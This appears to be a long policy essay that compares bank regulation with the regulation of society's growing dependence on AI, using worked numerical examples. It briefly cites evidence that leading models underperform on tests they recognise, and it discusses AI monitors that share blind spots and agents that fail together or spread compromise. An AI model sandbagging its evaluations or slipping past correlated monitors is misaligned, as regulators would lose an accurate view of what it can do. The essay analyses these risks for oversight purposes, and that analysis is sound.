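If the economy does not grow and the discount rate is 5%, the present value of all of a country's future output is 20 years of GDP. If reserve staff lower the probability of losing self-government by 0.1 percentage points, the rule is worthwhile for anyone who thinks that loss is as bad as losing a tenth of all future output. Many people would agree with that. If the ceiling lowers the probability by the same amount, it is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the loss is more than twice as bad as losing all future output, which is hard to defend.

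The method doesn't require an exact price on influence, and it avoids giving the harm the wrong sign because it no longer measures harm as a change in GDP. But it still requires an estimate of how much a rule reduces the probability of harm. Coates supports break-even analysis when either the costs or the benefits are known, but objects that regulators often know neither. He couldn't reliably quantify the total costs or the total benefits in any of his six cases. For gradual disempowerment, nobody can say which row of the table applies. The calculation is still useful for comparing rules, because it shows that the ceiling has to reduce the risk 25 times as much as the reserve staff to be equally worthwhile.

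### The value of keeping the choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately showed that ordinary calculations leave out a disadvantage of irreversible choices, which is that the decision-maker can no longer act on what they learn later. Economists call the value of being able to wait and use that information option value.

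Suppose a government is deciding whether to delegate all decisions about welfare benefits to AI. Delegating now would save 10 units in the first decade. In the second decade, delegation has a 70% chance of bringing a gain of 40 and a 30% chance of doing harm worth 60, including the loss of influence. The government will know by then which of the two outcomes to expect.

| | Delegate now, irreversibly | Wait ten years, then decide | Delegate now, reversibly |
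|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second decade, if delegation turns out well | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second decade, if it turns out badly | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected total | 20 | 28 | 38 |

Delegating irreversibly looks worthwhile on its own, with an expected gain of 20, but waiting is better. Delegating while keeping the ability to reverse is better than waiting, as long as keeping that ability costs less than 10. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to pay for reserve staff than to delay.

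The argument depends on the government learning something while it waits. If it learned nothing in ten years, it would face the same gamble a decade late, for an expected total of only 10. Much of the relevant knowledge may come only from using AI. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die because a hospital postponed a better diagnostic system. The figure of 60 for the harm is also a judgement. If an analyst used GDP to measure the harm, it might count as a gain, and there would then be no case for waiting.

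### Catastrophic tails

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when the worst outcomes are very bad and poorly understood. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 10%, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1%, a loss of 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. Such a distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman showed that fat tails can arise simply because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes, as is the case with gradual disempowerment.

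This is a good reason not to rely on a central estimate. But William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's most dramatic result, an unlimited willingness to pay for protection, holds only under special assumptions. Taken literally, it would also justify unlimited spending to prevent every other imaginable catastrophe. AI might help prevent some of those, such as pandemics, so limiting it could raise the risk of catastrophe. Weitzman's argument also covers only collapses in consumption, such as people becoming unable to feed themselves, so it doesn't apply to a future in which people are rich but powerless.

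### Self-government as a constraint

Countries don't usually abolish elections to speed up economic growth, and many people regard self-government as a right. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society would not trade basic liberties for economic gains. On this view, a legislature first decides which powers people must keep, and the regulator then uses cost-effectiveness analysis to find the cheapest way to protect them. Coates considers this analysis a potentially important tool because it compares the costs of different rules and takes the benefit as given.

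This approach avoids both the wrong sign and the need for a price. The best objection is that almost nobody treats self-government as absolute. If letting AI allocate ambulances saved thousands of lives a year, few people would insist on human dispatchers to preserve a small amount of influence. Democracies also give important decisions to people whom voters can't remove, such as judges and central bankers, partly to get better results.

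The example of central banks suggests a narrower constraint. Voters don't set interest rates, but in most countries their representatives can change the central bank's mandate or take its powers back. A legislature could allow wide delegation to AI and treat only the power to reverse it as a right. People who value the benefits of AI more than day-to-day influence could then have those benefits without making that choice for later generations. The legislature would still have to decide how much to spend on keeping the power usable, because a legal right to take tax assessment back from AI is little use once no human assessors remain.

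## Whether finance's advantages are overstated

Bank regulators can draw on accounts, crisis records and estimates of lost output, and regulators of AI mostly cannot. A sceptic could object that this comparison is unfair, because it sets more than 150 years of bank regulation against a few years of AI regulation. The argument has three steps:

1. Regulation created most of the measures and data that finance now has.
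2. Before that, banking was about as opaque as AI is today.
3. AI's lack of measures is therefore a reason to start building them, not a reason to give up on rules like those for banks.

### A century and a half of returns

By 1820, about 300 American banks were issuing their own paper money with little standardisation, as Conti-Brown and Vanatta recount in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025). During the Civil War, Congress introduced regular federal reporting through the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864. The Acts created a federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and required national banks to submit detailed statements of their condition every quarter. These statements were published in Washington and in each bank's hometown newspaper.

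A bank that knows the reporting date can make itself look safer for that day, for instance by calling in loans to show more cash. According to Haldane and Madouros, the government switched to surprise dates in 1869 to prevent this, and people began to call the returns "call reports". The problem may have been smaller than observers thought. Hoag (2016), in *National bank window dressing and the call loan market, 1865–1872*, found no systematic rise in New York's interest rate on loans repayable on demand just before the reporting dates. According to *"Window Dressing" in Bank Reports*, the Comptroller complained in 1963 that supervisors no longer used the reports to surprise banks, as they had recently asked for figures as of the last business day of June.

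Checking the returns was harder than collecting them. One early New York superintendent complained that he seemed responsible for the truth of bankers' statements but had no means of verifying them (Financial History, 2025). Federal examiners could inspect banks, but in 1887 one examiner was responsible for 90 banks in seven states, from Florida to Arkansas. The OCC adds that examiners at first had very little guidance and many had never compared notes with a colleague.

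Britain started much later. Until the late 1970s, a team of about 30 people at the Bank of England supervised banks informally. The first regular returns, in 1974, could have around 150 entries, and George Blunden, a senior official at the Bank, worried that even this was becoming "excessively complicated". By 2012 British banks had to fill in more than 7,500 entries. The extra data was not always better, because banks had meanwhile learned to game their risk weights.

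These rules also give economists much of their evidence. Liberty Street Economics' *Insights from Newly Digitized Banking Data, 1867‑1904* (2023) calls the American reports one of the most-used data sources in banking and finance. *Historical Call Reports* (2026) contains the balance sheets of all national banks from 1863 to 1941, which exist in one place because the OCC required banks to submit them. Regulators had far less information about shadow banks, which did not file bank returns.

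All this supports the first step of the argument. Mehta adds that regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks depended on one another, and that a reporting system for AI would allow similar measurements. By that standard, it is far too early to conclude that nobody can measure how AI companies depend on shared suppliers.

### How the minimum became 8%

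Regulators long doubted that they could set a useful minimum for bank capital. Swiss officials drafting a banking law in the 1930s wanted capital to depend on each bank's risks, but concluded that measuring those risks was "not like reading the temperature on a thermometer" (Amrein, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, 2024). They settled for two ratios, one for mortgages and government securities and another for everything else. In 1952, the Federal Reserve's board decided that no formula could replace sound judgment about a bank's capital (Federal Reserve History, *Bank Capital Standards*, 2024). American regulators began to agree on a common definition of capital only in 1981, when they also introduced minimum ratios for most banks.

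The international minimum capital ratio came out of a negotiation. In 1984 Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker proposed a leverage ratio of 5%, but other countries' central bank governors rejected it. A risk-weighted ratio of 10% was proposed in 1985 and one of 9% in 1987, before the Basel Committee agreed on 8%. Most of the banks it had analysed already had ratios between 7% and 10%. The Committee also compromised on what counted as capital, because British and American banks needed to include some long-term debt to meet the requirement.

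Jackson, Perraudin and Saporta (2002), in *Regulatory and 'economic' solvency standards for internationally active banks*, explain that regulators set the minimum capital requirement at 8% because that was the lowest level among banks that seemed to follow best practice. Regulators did not derive it from an acceptable rate of failure. Fourteen years later, Jackson and colleagues estimated that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 banks that lent to companies and held only the minimum capital would fail within a year, though they warn that their model may make banks look safer than they are.

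A health regulator could begin in the same way. If well-run hospitals can cover 70% to 90% of urgent scans without AI, the regulator could make 70% the minimum and find out later how much protection it provides.

But common practice was a better guide in banking than it would be here. Jackson and colleagues found that most international banks held considerably more capital than the rules required. They suggest that banks did so because they needed a good credit rating to trade in important markets, although they don't consider the evidence conclusive. Hospitals face no similar pressure from trading partners to keep reserve radiologists, so their 70% might reflect little more than what their budgets allowed.

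### What banks already had

The second step of the argument is weaker, because banks kept accounts in money before any regulator asked for them. A lender needs accounts to know who owes it money. The 1791 charter of the First Bank of the United States let Congress inspect the general accounts in the bank's books, so Congress could assume the bank would keep books. Anyone with a banknote could also run a simple test of an early American bank by asking it to exchange the note for coin.

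British banks show the difference between an undisclosed figure and one that does not exist. Until 1969, the big British banks kept part of their capital out of their published accounts. When they disclosed it, the reported reserves of the five largest rose by £480 million, or almost 3% of their total balance sheets, and British banks' average ratio of capital to assets rose to 7.4%. The published accounts had apparently left out more than a third of the capital. The banks already knew the correct figure, so they only had to publish it.

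If a town's housing officer gradually starts approving whatever an AI suggests, the town has no existing figure for this that it could disclose. A regulator could require the town to report what share of decisions AI makes, but someone would first have to define when an AI system has made a decision and then watch officials at work. Swiss officials in the 1930s had no measure of risk either, but they could see from a bank's accounts how many mortgages it held.

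### Crises and the will to build

The sceptic's history also leaves out why regulators built these tools. Amrein compares three countries. In Switzerland, two big banks came close to default during the Great Depression, and the country introduced capital requirements in 1935. British banks got through the 1930s without a crisis, and capital remained almost irrelevant to British regulators until 1973, when falling property prices threatened many smaller lenders that nobody supervised. The Bank of England set up a banking supervision division soon afterwards, and regular returns began in 1974.

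In all three countries, bank failures or near-failures came before the rules, though a crisis alone is not enough to produce them. The United States had a severe crisis in the 1930s but had no general minimum capital ratio until 1981.

An AI outage that closed hospitals for a week might similarly persuade a government to demand reports on manual fallback, but a slow loss of influence may never produce such an event. Paech also argues that business practices become harder to undo with each year that passes without rules. He cites the EU's decision to exempt AI systems that companies deploy before its new deadlines. Financial crises were rare and costly, but countries recovered from each one, so bank regulators could take more than a century over their measures. The sceptic is right that regulators should build measures for AI, but they would have to do it faster than bank regulators did and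 with less to prompt them.

### Stability as a shared objective

Bank supervisors also had a shared objective, stability, which Paech finds missing from digital regulation.

Agreement in finance was never complete, however. In the 1950s British banks wanted to raise more capital, but the Bank of England refused until 1958 because it gave priority to monetary policy. The banks' average ratio of capital to assets fell as low as 2.4% in 1953. Even the 1988 agreement had two aims. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, members wanted to strengthen the banking system and to remove the unfair advantage that banks gained from lax national rules.

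Commercial rivalry may have contributed as much to that agreement as the wish for stability did. Congress pressed for common standards partly because Japanese banks operated with less capital than their American competitors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed the Basel Committee and agreed on joint rules, which they extended to Japan later that year. The Committee's remaining members reached a deal in December.

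Human influence could serve as a shared objective for AI only in a narrow form, because people disagree about how much of it to keep. It also matters whose influence a rule protects. A government could claim that humans remain in charge because a few officials control its AI systems, even if voters have no influence.

Keeping the power to take back delegated decisions is a more promising aim, because people who disagree about how much to delegate can still agree that they may want to change their minds. This aim would at least give regulators in different sectors of a democracy a common purpose, though a government that does not answer to voters has little reason to adopt it.

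Rivalry between countries would also help less than it did in 1988. A foreign bank with little capital can undercut its competitors and damage them when it fails, so other countries have good reason to insist on minimum capital. If a neighbouring country dismisses its tax assessors, others suffer little direct harm and may feel pressure to make the same savings. Paech recommends that countries make access to their markets conditional, which would give them some power over foreign companies. A country could, for example, bar AI suppliers from selling to its hospitals unless the suppliers help test manual fallback. That would protect its own hospitals without an international agreement.

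### Where AI is easier to regulate

AI regulators also have some advantages over bank supervisors. They can rerun a model under controlled conditions, whereas bank supervisors can't rerun the 2008 crisis with more capital in Lehman Brothers. Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether its model treats claimants differently by neighbourhood. It runs 1,000 old claims through the model twice, once as they are and once with only the postcode changed. If refusals rise from 20 to 35, and repeated runs without the change give about 20 each time, the change of postcode caused the increase.

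These tests have limits. Mehta notes that outside evaluators often have less access to a model than the company's own testers, and cites evidence that leading models can underperform on tests they recognise. Access is easier with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the agency may have modified its copy, so the regulator has to test that copy rather than the original.

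Even if rerunning old claims tested the model perfectly, it would not show how the model affects the society that uses it, such as whether officials have stopped reading new claims or whether voters still expect a minister to answer for the results. Regulators could study some of these effects by, for example, randomly choosing 40 of 80 benefit offices to keep human review for two years, then comparing how well officials in both groups decide cases without AI. But an office that lost its skilled staff could still hire from offices that had kept theirs, so the experiment would understate the harm of ending review in all 80.

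Usage logs are another advantage for AI oversight. A quarterly return shows a bank's position on four days a year, whereas an AI company can log every request that passes through its servers. An institution would find it hard to disguise its behaviour across a whole year of requests. However, if a tax office runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't log its requests. The law could require the office to keep its own logs, which is realistic for public agencies but much less so for millions of small firms.

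Logs also contain medical histories and benefit claims, so a regulator should not be free to read them all. AI companies could report totals instead, such as how many claims each agency sends and how many of those are sent without anyone typing them in. The regulator would have to trust the companies' figures, as the New York superintendent had to trust the bankers', unless inspectors could check a sample of the logs in confidence. Bank supervisors have long worked with confidential data. In 1980 the Bank of England argued that publishing capital ratios could make it harder for a bank in trouble to raise money.

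Relying on companies to share data voluntarily would be risky. Before 1914, American banks settled payments through private clearing houses. When a panic led banks to stop paying out cash, the clearing houses cut off information about individual banks, according to *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016). An AI company might also withhold information during a serious failure. Mehta also worries that the government could use safety reports to spy on AI companies or coerce them, and proposes a law that limits what the government may do with the data and penalises other uses.

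An AI regulator also has fewer companies to monitor than the bank examiner of 1887 did. Paech observes that a handful of firms provide the hardware, cloud capacity and models that others depend on. Three companies dominate the business market for language models, so a reporting duty on those three would cover most of it. That could change if customers moved to open-weight models, since developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

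Regulators could still track the chips, which are physical objects from few manufacturers. This would help them watch the race to train the most capable models, but they could miss a town hall that decides housing applications with a modest model, which needs few chips. Even if few companies supply the models, thousands of institutions decide what to delegate to them, and regulators need information from those institutions too.

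### Inherent and acquired advantages

Most of finance's advantages come partly from the nature of money and lending and partly from what people had to build.

| Advantage | Inherent in finance | Acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Banks record loans and debts in money | Definitions of capital, risk weights and the 8% minimum |
| Visible exposures | Lenders keep records because they want repayment | Standard returns, examiners and public disclosure |
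| Record of crises | Crises recur, and countries recover from them | Databases and early-warning models |
| Backstop | A central bank can create the money that banks lack | Rules on collateral and moral hazard |
| Harm priced in money | Crises reduce output | Estimates of how much they cost |
| Shared objective | Hardly anybody wants bank runs | International agreement on how to prevent them |

The sceptic is right about the advantages that finance acquired. AI regulators can start on definitions, returns and inspections now, and the first versions can be as crude as the 150 entries of 1974 or the 8% capital ratio of 1988. But reporting rules cannot create the advantages that are inherent to finance. For example, perfect returns from every hospital would not supply the missing radiologists.

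Finance's inherent advantages matter more for some AI harms than for others. AI outages share several of them in a weaker form, since outages recur, cost money and usually end. Regulators can therefore learn from outages much as bank supervisors learned from financial crises. A gradual loss of human influence may have none of these features, and better records would not create them.

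## Tools that need no common unit, crisis record or backstop

A regulator can test whether a hospital copes for a week without AI, even if nobody has agreed on how to measure dependence on AI and no crisis has been recorded. Several tools that bank regulators adopted after 2008 require similarly little. They suit AI failures fairly well, but each needs a change before it protects human influence.

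### Designating firms that are hard to replace

The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks by the damage their failure would do. Five categories count for 20% each: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank's services, such as processing payments, would be to replace. The banks with the highest scores must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets.

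*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) describes this approach as a clear success and cites a sharp fall in American bank failures after the reforms. That is weak evidence, because failures also fall when a crisis ends, and most American banks that fail are far too small for designation. Banks do respond to the scores, though not always as regulators intended. Some shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year to lower their score, so in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the whole year.

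Financial regulators have begun to designate technology suppliers too. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, an overseer can inspect a designated supplier, demand information and issue recommendations. One criterion for designation is whether customers have suitable alternatives. Regulators designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials indicated on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

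Britain has designated nine suppliers as critical third parties, none of them a specialist AI developer, and oversees only specific services they provide to finance (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Yet a survey by British regulators found third-party AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' remit, so designating them would fill a gap.

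These rules come closer to addressing dependence than the AI Act, which starts from what a model can do. Mehta proposes a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", companies selected by their capabilities, their concentration of computing power or how deeply other organisations have built on their products. Only the last criterion is about dependence.

A regulator could measure how hard a supplier is to replace by the service its customers would lose while they switched. Suppose supplier A serves 1,000 benefit offices that could each switch in a day, and supplier B serves 40 that would each need 120 days. The offices would lose 1,000 office-days of service if A failed and 4,800 if B failed, so B is the more critical supplier even though it has far fewer customers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which proposes bringing AI into the rules that keep financial firms' services running,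 leaves such a score to future work. The calculation is simple within one line of work, but the offices' estimates of their own switching times would need testing.

If offices could switch AI suppliers instantly, every supplier would score zero, even if no official had made a decision for years. To protect human influence, a legislature would have to designate functions instead of suppliers. It might designate functions such as deciding who gets benefits, drafting laws and sending people to prison, and apply stricter rules wherever AI makes most of the decisions, however many companies could supply the AI.

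### Plans for withdrawing an AI system

A bank's living will describes which parts of the bank the authorities could sell or close, and what those parts supply to one another. Writing the plan can expose problems early. Suppose a bank intends to sell its healthy retail business if its trading business fails, then discovers that retail payments run on computers the trading business owns. It can separate the two businesses' systems while it is still solvent.

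The evidence on whether authorities will follow such plans in a crisis is mixed. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in 2023, the government instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Some of the preparation still helped, because the authorities could wipe out about 16 billion francs of bonds issued to absorb losses.

An AI withdrawal plan could expose hidden dependence in the same way. A benefits agency might plan to pass claims to its appeals team if it had to switch off its model, then learn that the appeals team uses the same model to summarise files and that an outside firm's fraud checks also run on it. A regulator that collected such plans could also see when several agencies were counting on the same reserve staff.

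Mehta counts AI developers' earlier pledges to pause as a partial precedent for such plans, but notes that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models, with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports". Mehta thinks this strengthens the case for a formal requirement. Even a firm pledge to pause would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a company that stops developing its next model doesn't have to work out what its customers would do without the current one.

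A living will takes effect when a bank fails, but an AI system that has taken over a town's housing decisions may never fail. A plan to protect human influence therefore needs another trigger, such as a town council vote to take the decisions back even though the system works well. The plan would have to specify who gives the order, which officials take over, and the rules for allocating housing in a form that people can apply. If those rules exist only in the model's behaviour, the town should find that out before the vote.

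### A week without AI

In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against a severe recession, found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital, and published the results. The tests helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not. But stress tests can miss the real danger. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test of its capital in July 2011, then ran out of funding and needed a rescue three months later.

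British financial firms have to test their operations as well as their balance sheets. Each firm must set a limit on how long an important service can be down and show that it could stay within that limit during a severe but plausible disruption. A government could require the same of a ministry or hospital that relies on AI.

Suppose a benefits ministry receives 10,000 claims a day, 2,000 of them urgent, and AI normally decides them all. In an exercise lasting five working days, staff decide claims without the AI. They complete 4,000 a day, which leaves a backlog of 30,000. Once the AI is back in use, the ministry can process 3,000 more claims a day than it receives, so it clears the backlog in ten working days. The table shows how the regulator might score the exercise, using criteria it published beforehand.

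| Test | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims decided within two days | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong decisions in a rechecked sample | At most 4% | 3% |
| Time to clear the backlog | At most 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Staff apply a new eligibility rule that the minister announces on the first day | By the fifth day | Not achieved |

The ministry can keep paying people, but its staff cannot change how it decides who gets paid. A test of continuity alone would have missed this, much as the test of Dexia's capital missed the bank's funding problems. If failing any of the four counts as failing the exercise, the ministry should not be allowed to delegate more until it repeats the exercise and passes.

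The regulator could run another test of influence with the AI switched on. It would hide 20 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and count how many the officials overrule. If they catch 18, their review is a real check on the AI, but if they catch only two, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

Switching off the AI for an exercise could harm claimants or patients, so a hospital might begin by having radiologists read copies of scans while the AI keeps running. This is safer but less realistic, because nobody has to deal with delayed patients. If the ministry knows the date of an exercise, it can cancel holidays and hire temporary staff, so the regulator should announce only the quarter.

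Mendonca and Baily suggest scenarios for financial firms in which one event affects many institutions at once, such as the failure of a large cloud provider or a disruption to chip supplies. A regulator could test hospitals by switching off their AI a few hospitals at a time, because switching it off in all of them on the same day would be reckless. It could then add up the reserve staff that all of them would call on.

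### Concentration limits and proof of substitutability

A bank may generally lend no more than 25% of its core capital to a single borrower or group of connected borrowers. With capital of 5, the limit is 1.25, so the bank can survive even if the borrower repays nothing. Nobody has to predict which borrower will fail. But the rule does not stop a hundred banks from all lending to the same company.

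Mendonca and Baily want financial firms that rely on a single AI provider to face similar limits. Instead of holding capital buffers, the most important providers would have to prove that they have backup systems and that customers could switch to a substitute. This makes sense in one respect, because a second system can keep a service running when money can't. But a second AI system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault, whereas capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it.

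The benefit of a limit depends on how much work staff can do without AI. Suppose 100 hospitals each read 1,000 scans a day, and staff at each hospital can read 500 without AI. At first, half the hospitals use only supplier A and the other half use only supplier B. Then a regulator makes every hospital split its scans equally between the two.

| | Each hospital uses one supplier | Each hospital uses both |
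|---|---|---|
| Scans a day that lose AI if A fails | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Of these, scans that staff can read | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Scans left unread each day | 25,000 | 0 |
| Scans left unread each day if A and B fail together | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The limit spreads the damage thinly enough for each hospital's staff to handle, though it doesn't reduce the country's reliance on A. It doesn't help if A and B run on the same underlying model and that model fails. Because three companies dominate the market, hospitals may struggle to find independent suppliers.

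A supplier also needs spare capacity to replace another. If two suppliers share the work equally and one fails, the other has to double its output. With five, each of the other four has to add only 25%. A hospital could test whether it can switch by sending all its scans to its second supplier for one week a year and checking whether doctors miss more tumours.

None of this gives people more say, because an office that divides its decisions among five AI systems has delegated as much as an office that uses one. A regulator could change this by counting all AI systems as one supplier, so that a 50% limit would leave at least half the decisions to people. Mendonca and Baily don't propose such a cap on delegation. They consider job loss a deeper challenge than financial instability, but the remedy they offer is mainly training.

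### Supervisors assigned to one firm

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important American banking groups. Such teams read internal reports, some of them daily. They also meet managers regularly and ask them how they reached particular decisions. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that supervisors have both access to private information and wide discretion. They can interview employees at all levels, examine a product before its launch, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

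*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that supervisors often use this power effectively, even though they sometimes face little accountability. But they don't always use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors should have acted more forcefully.

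Continuous supervision would suit the leading AI developers because there are few of them and they change their models often. Placing teams of 20 at three companies would take only 60 people, though it might be hard to find enough with the right skills. The teams could also see models that staff use internally before release, but they would learn little about how customers such as a tax office use the product.

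To protect influence, a government would need similar teams in the institutions that delegate the most to AI. A team in a ministry could ask when an official last overruled the AI, and whether ministers ever see options the AI did not draft. Such questions require judgement but no numerical threshold, which helps when nobody knows where to set one. The team would still need a law that defines what it must protect, and it should report to the legislature, since it would otherwise be supervising its own employer.

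Supervisors who spend years with one institution may come to share its outlook. Bank regulators try to limit this by moving staff between firms and by examining the same practice at several firms at once. The second method would also help detect slow drift. If 20 agencies have all stopped reading rejected claims, a team that compares them will notice the pattern, while a team at one agency may accept that agency's explanation.

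### The risk that monitoring cannot remove

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that supervisors cannot control every risk by watching for trouble. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, dated this preliminary monograph August 2026. They study AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments, when many agents run on the same underlying model. In their basic model, the harm from each agent has two parts:

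harm = shared shock + the agent's own errors

The shared shock might be a fault in the common model. It has size M and occurs with probability p. The agents' own errors are independent and have an average of μ. Across a large number of agents, these errors average out, but the shock hits all of them together. Nagaraj and Lee measure the risk by the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases, which approaches

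M × p / 5% + μ

With their illustrative values of 1 for M, 3% for p and 0.15 for μ, the shared shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases. The average across those worst cases is therefore 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75, compared with 0.18 across all cases. Adding another million agents would not lower the worst-case average, but removing the shared shock would reduce it to 0.15.

A second result concerns harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment that cannot be recalled. Let g be the share of agents exposed to the shared shock and c the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. Prevention here means making the dangerous action impossible in advance, for instance by denying the agent permission to make large payments. With another set of illustrative numbers, the harm in the worst 5% of cases is

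0.01 + 0.294 × g × (1 − c)

| Measure | Harm in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|
| None, with every agent exposed | 0.304 |
| Any amount of monitoring | 0.304 |
| Half the agents no longer exposed to the shared shock | 0.157 |
| Prevention at half strength | 0.157 |
| Both of the last two | 0.084 |

Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that reviewers can respond to the irreversible action only after it happens, and it follows that monitoring has no effect. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second, but wrong for the refusal of a benefit claim, which an official can reverse the next morning.

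Separating agents into groups can also fail to contain an outbreak, because splitting their software links into separate networks does not block messages between them. Suppose each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average through software links. An outbreak that spreads only this way dies out. If each compromised agent also persuades 0.4 others through messages, the total is 1.2, and by Nagaraj and Lee's formula an outbreak can reach about 31% of all agents. Agents that run on different models can also fail together if they defer to one another more under stress.

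The monitors can have the same weakness, because AI monitors built on one model share its blind spots. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors cuts the variance of the error to 37% of a single monitor's, but averaging a thousand only cuts it to about 30%. A regulator would do better to add different kinds of monitors, including people.

The mathematics isn't specific to finance, and Nagaraj and Lee also apply it to agents that write code or assess patients. Its assumption of a sudden shock is a greater limitation. Gradual disempowerment may take decades, so monitoring could give people time to act before it became permanent. Using a variety of models would help less against gradual disempowerment than against a shock, because every office could use a different model and still delegate every decision to it.

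The point about shared causes does carry over, because having many offices does not average out a pressure to cut costs that they all face. The case for prevention also carries over, although preventing a slow drift means deciding in advance which decisions to keep. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative and that estimating real ones remains an open problem, so a regulator can use their model to compare kinds of measures but not to decide how many agents may share an AI model.

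### Choices that no single firm controls

Most of these tools act on large organisations, but structural risk also comes from many small choices. Suppose 10,000 employers each replace three junior staff with AI. No single employer is important enough for designation, a living will or its own team of supervisors, and the AI supplier would pass a stress test. Yet together the employers remove 30,000 jobs in which people would have learned a profession.

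Appealing to those employers may not work. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, of cyberattacks that spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm to others. Its best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do, so bringing firms together to talk would not help. In an illustrative network of 200 firms, requiring each to spend what was best for the whole network cut expected harm by 39%. Delegation is partly similar, since an employer saves trainees' wages and does not pay for the shortage of experts 20 years later. An agreement might help where employers delegate only to keep up with rivals, but 10,000 employers could hardly negotiate one.

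To address this kind of problem in finance, many countries limit how much anyone can borrow against a house, for example to 90% of its value. The limit applies to each mortgage, so it works even if no single borrower matters to the financial system. An AI version would apply to each decision of a certain kind, whoever makes it. For example, a law could require a named person to read the file before any landlord evicts a tenant, whether the landlord owns three flats or 30,000. To support the training of beginners, a government could charge every employer a small levy and return the money to those that train them.

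Regulators can enforce mortgage limits because borrowers must use one of a fairly small number of lenders. AI suppliers could play a similar role, for instance by requiring business customers to declare when they use a model for evictions and keeping a record for inspectors. But a landlord who runs a downloaded model on his own computer bypasses the supplier, and even an honest declaration is poor evidence that anyone read the case file.

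Governments' own choices are the hardest to regulate. A ministry can designate a supplier, but there is no regulator that can easily do the same to a ministry. Courts, legislatures and audit offices can check it if they haven't delegated their own work to the same AI systems. A government that fears falling behind a rival state may also exempt its army and security services from all these rules.
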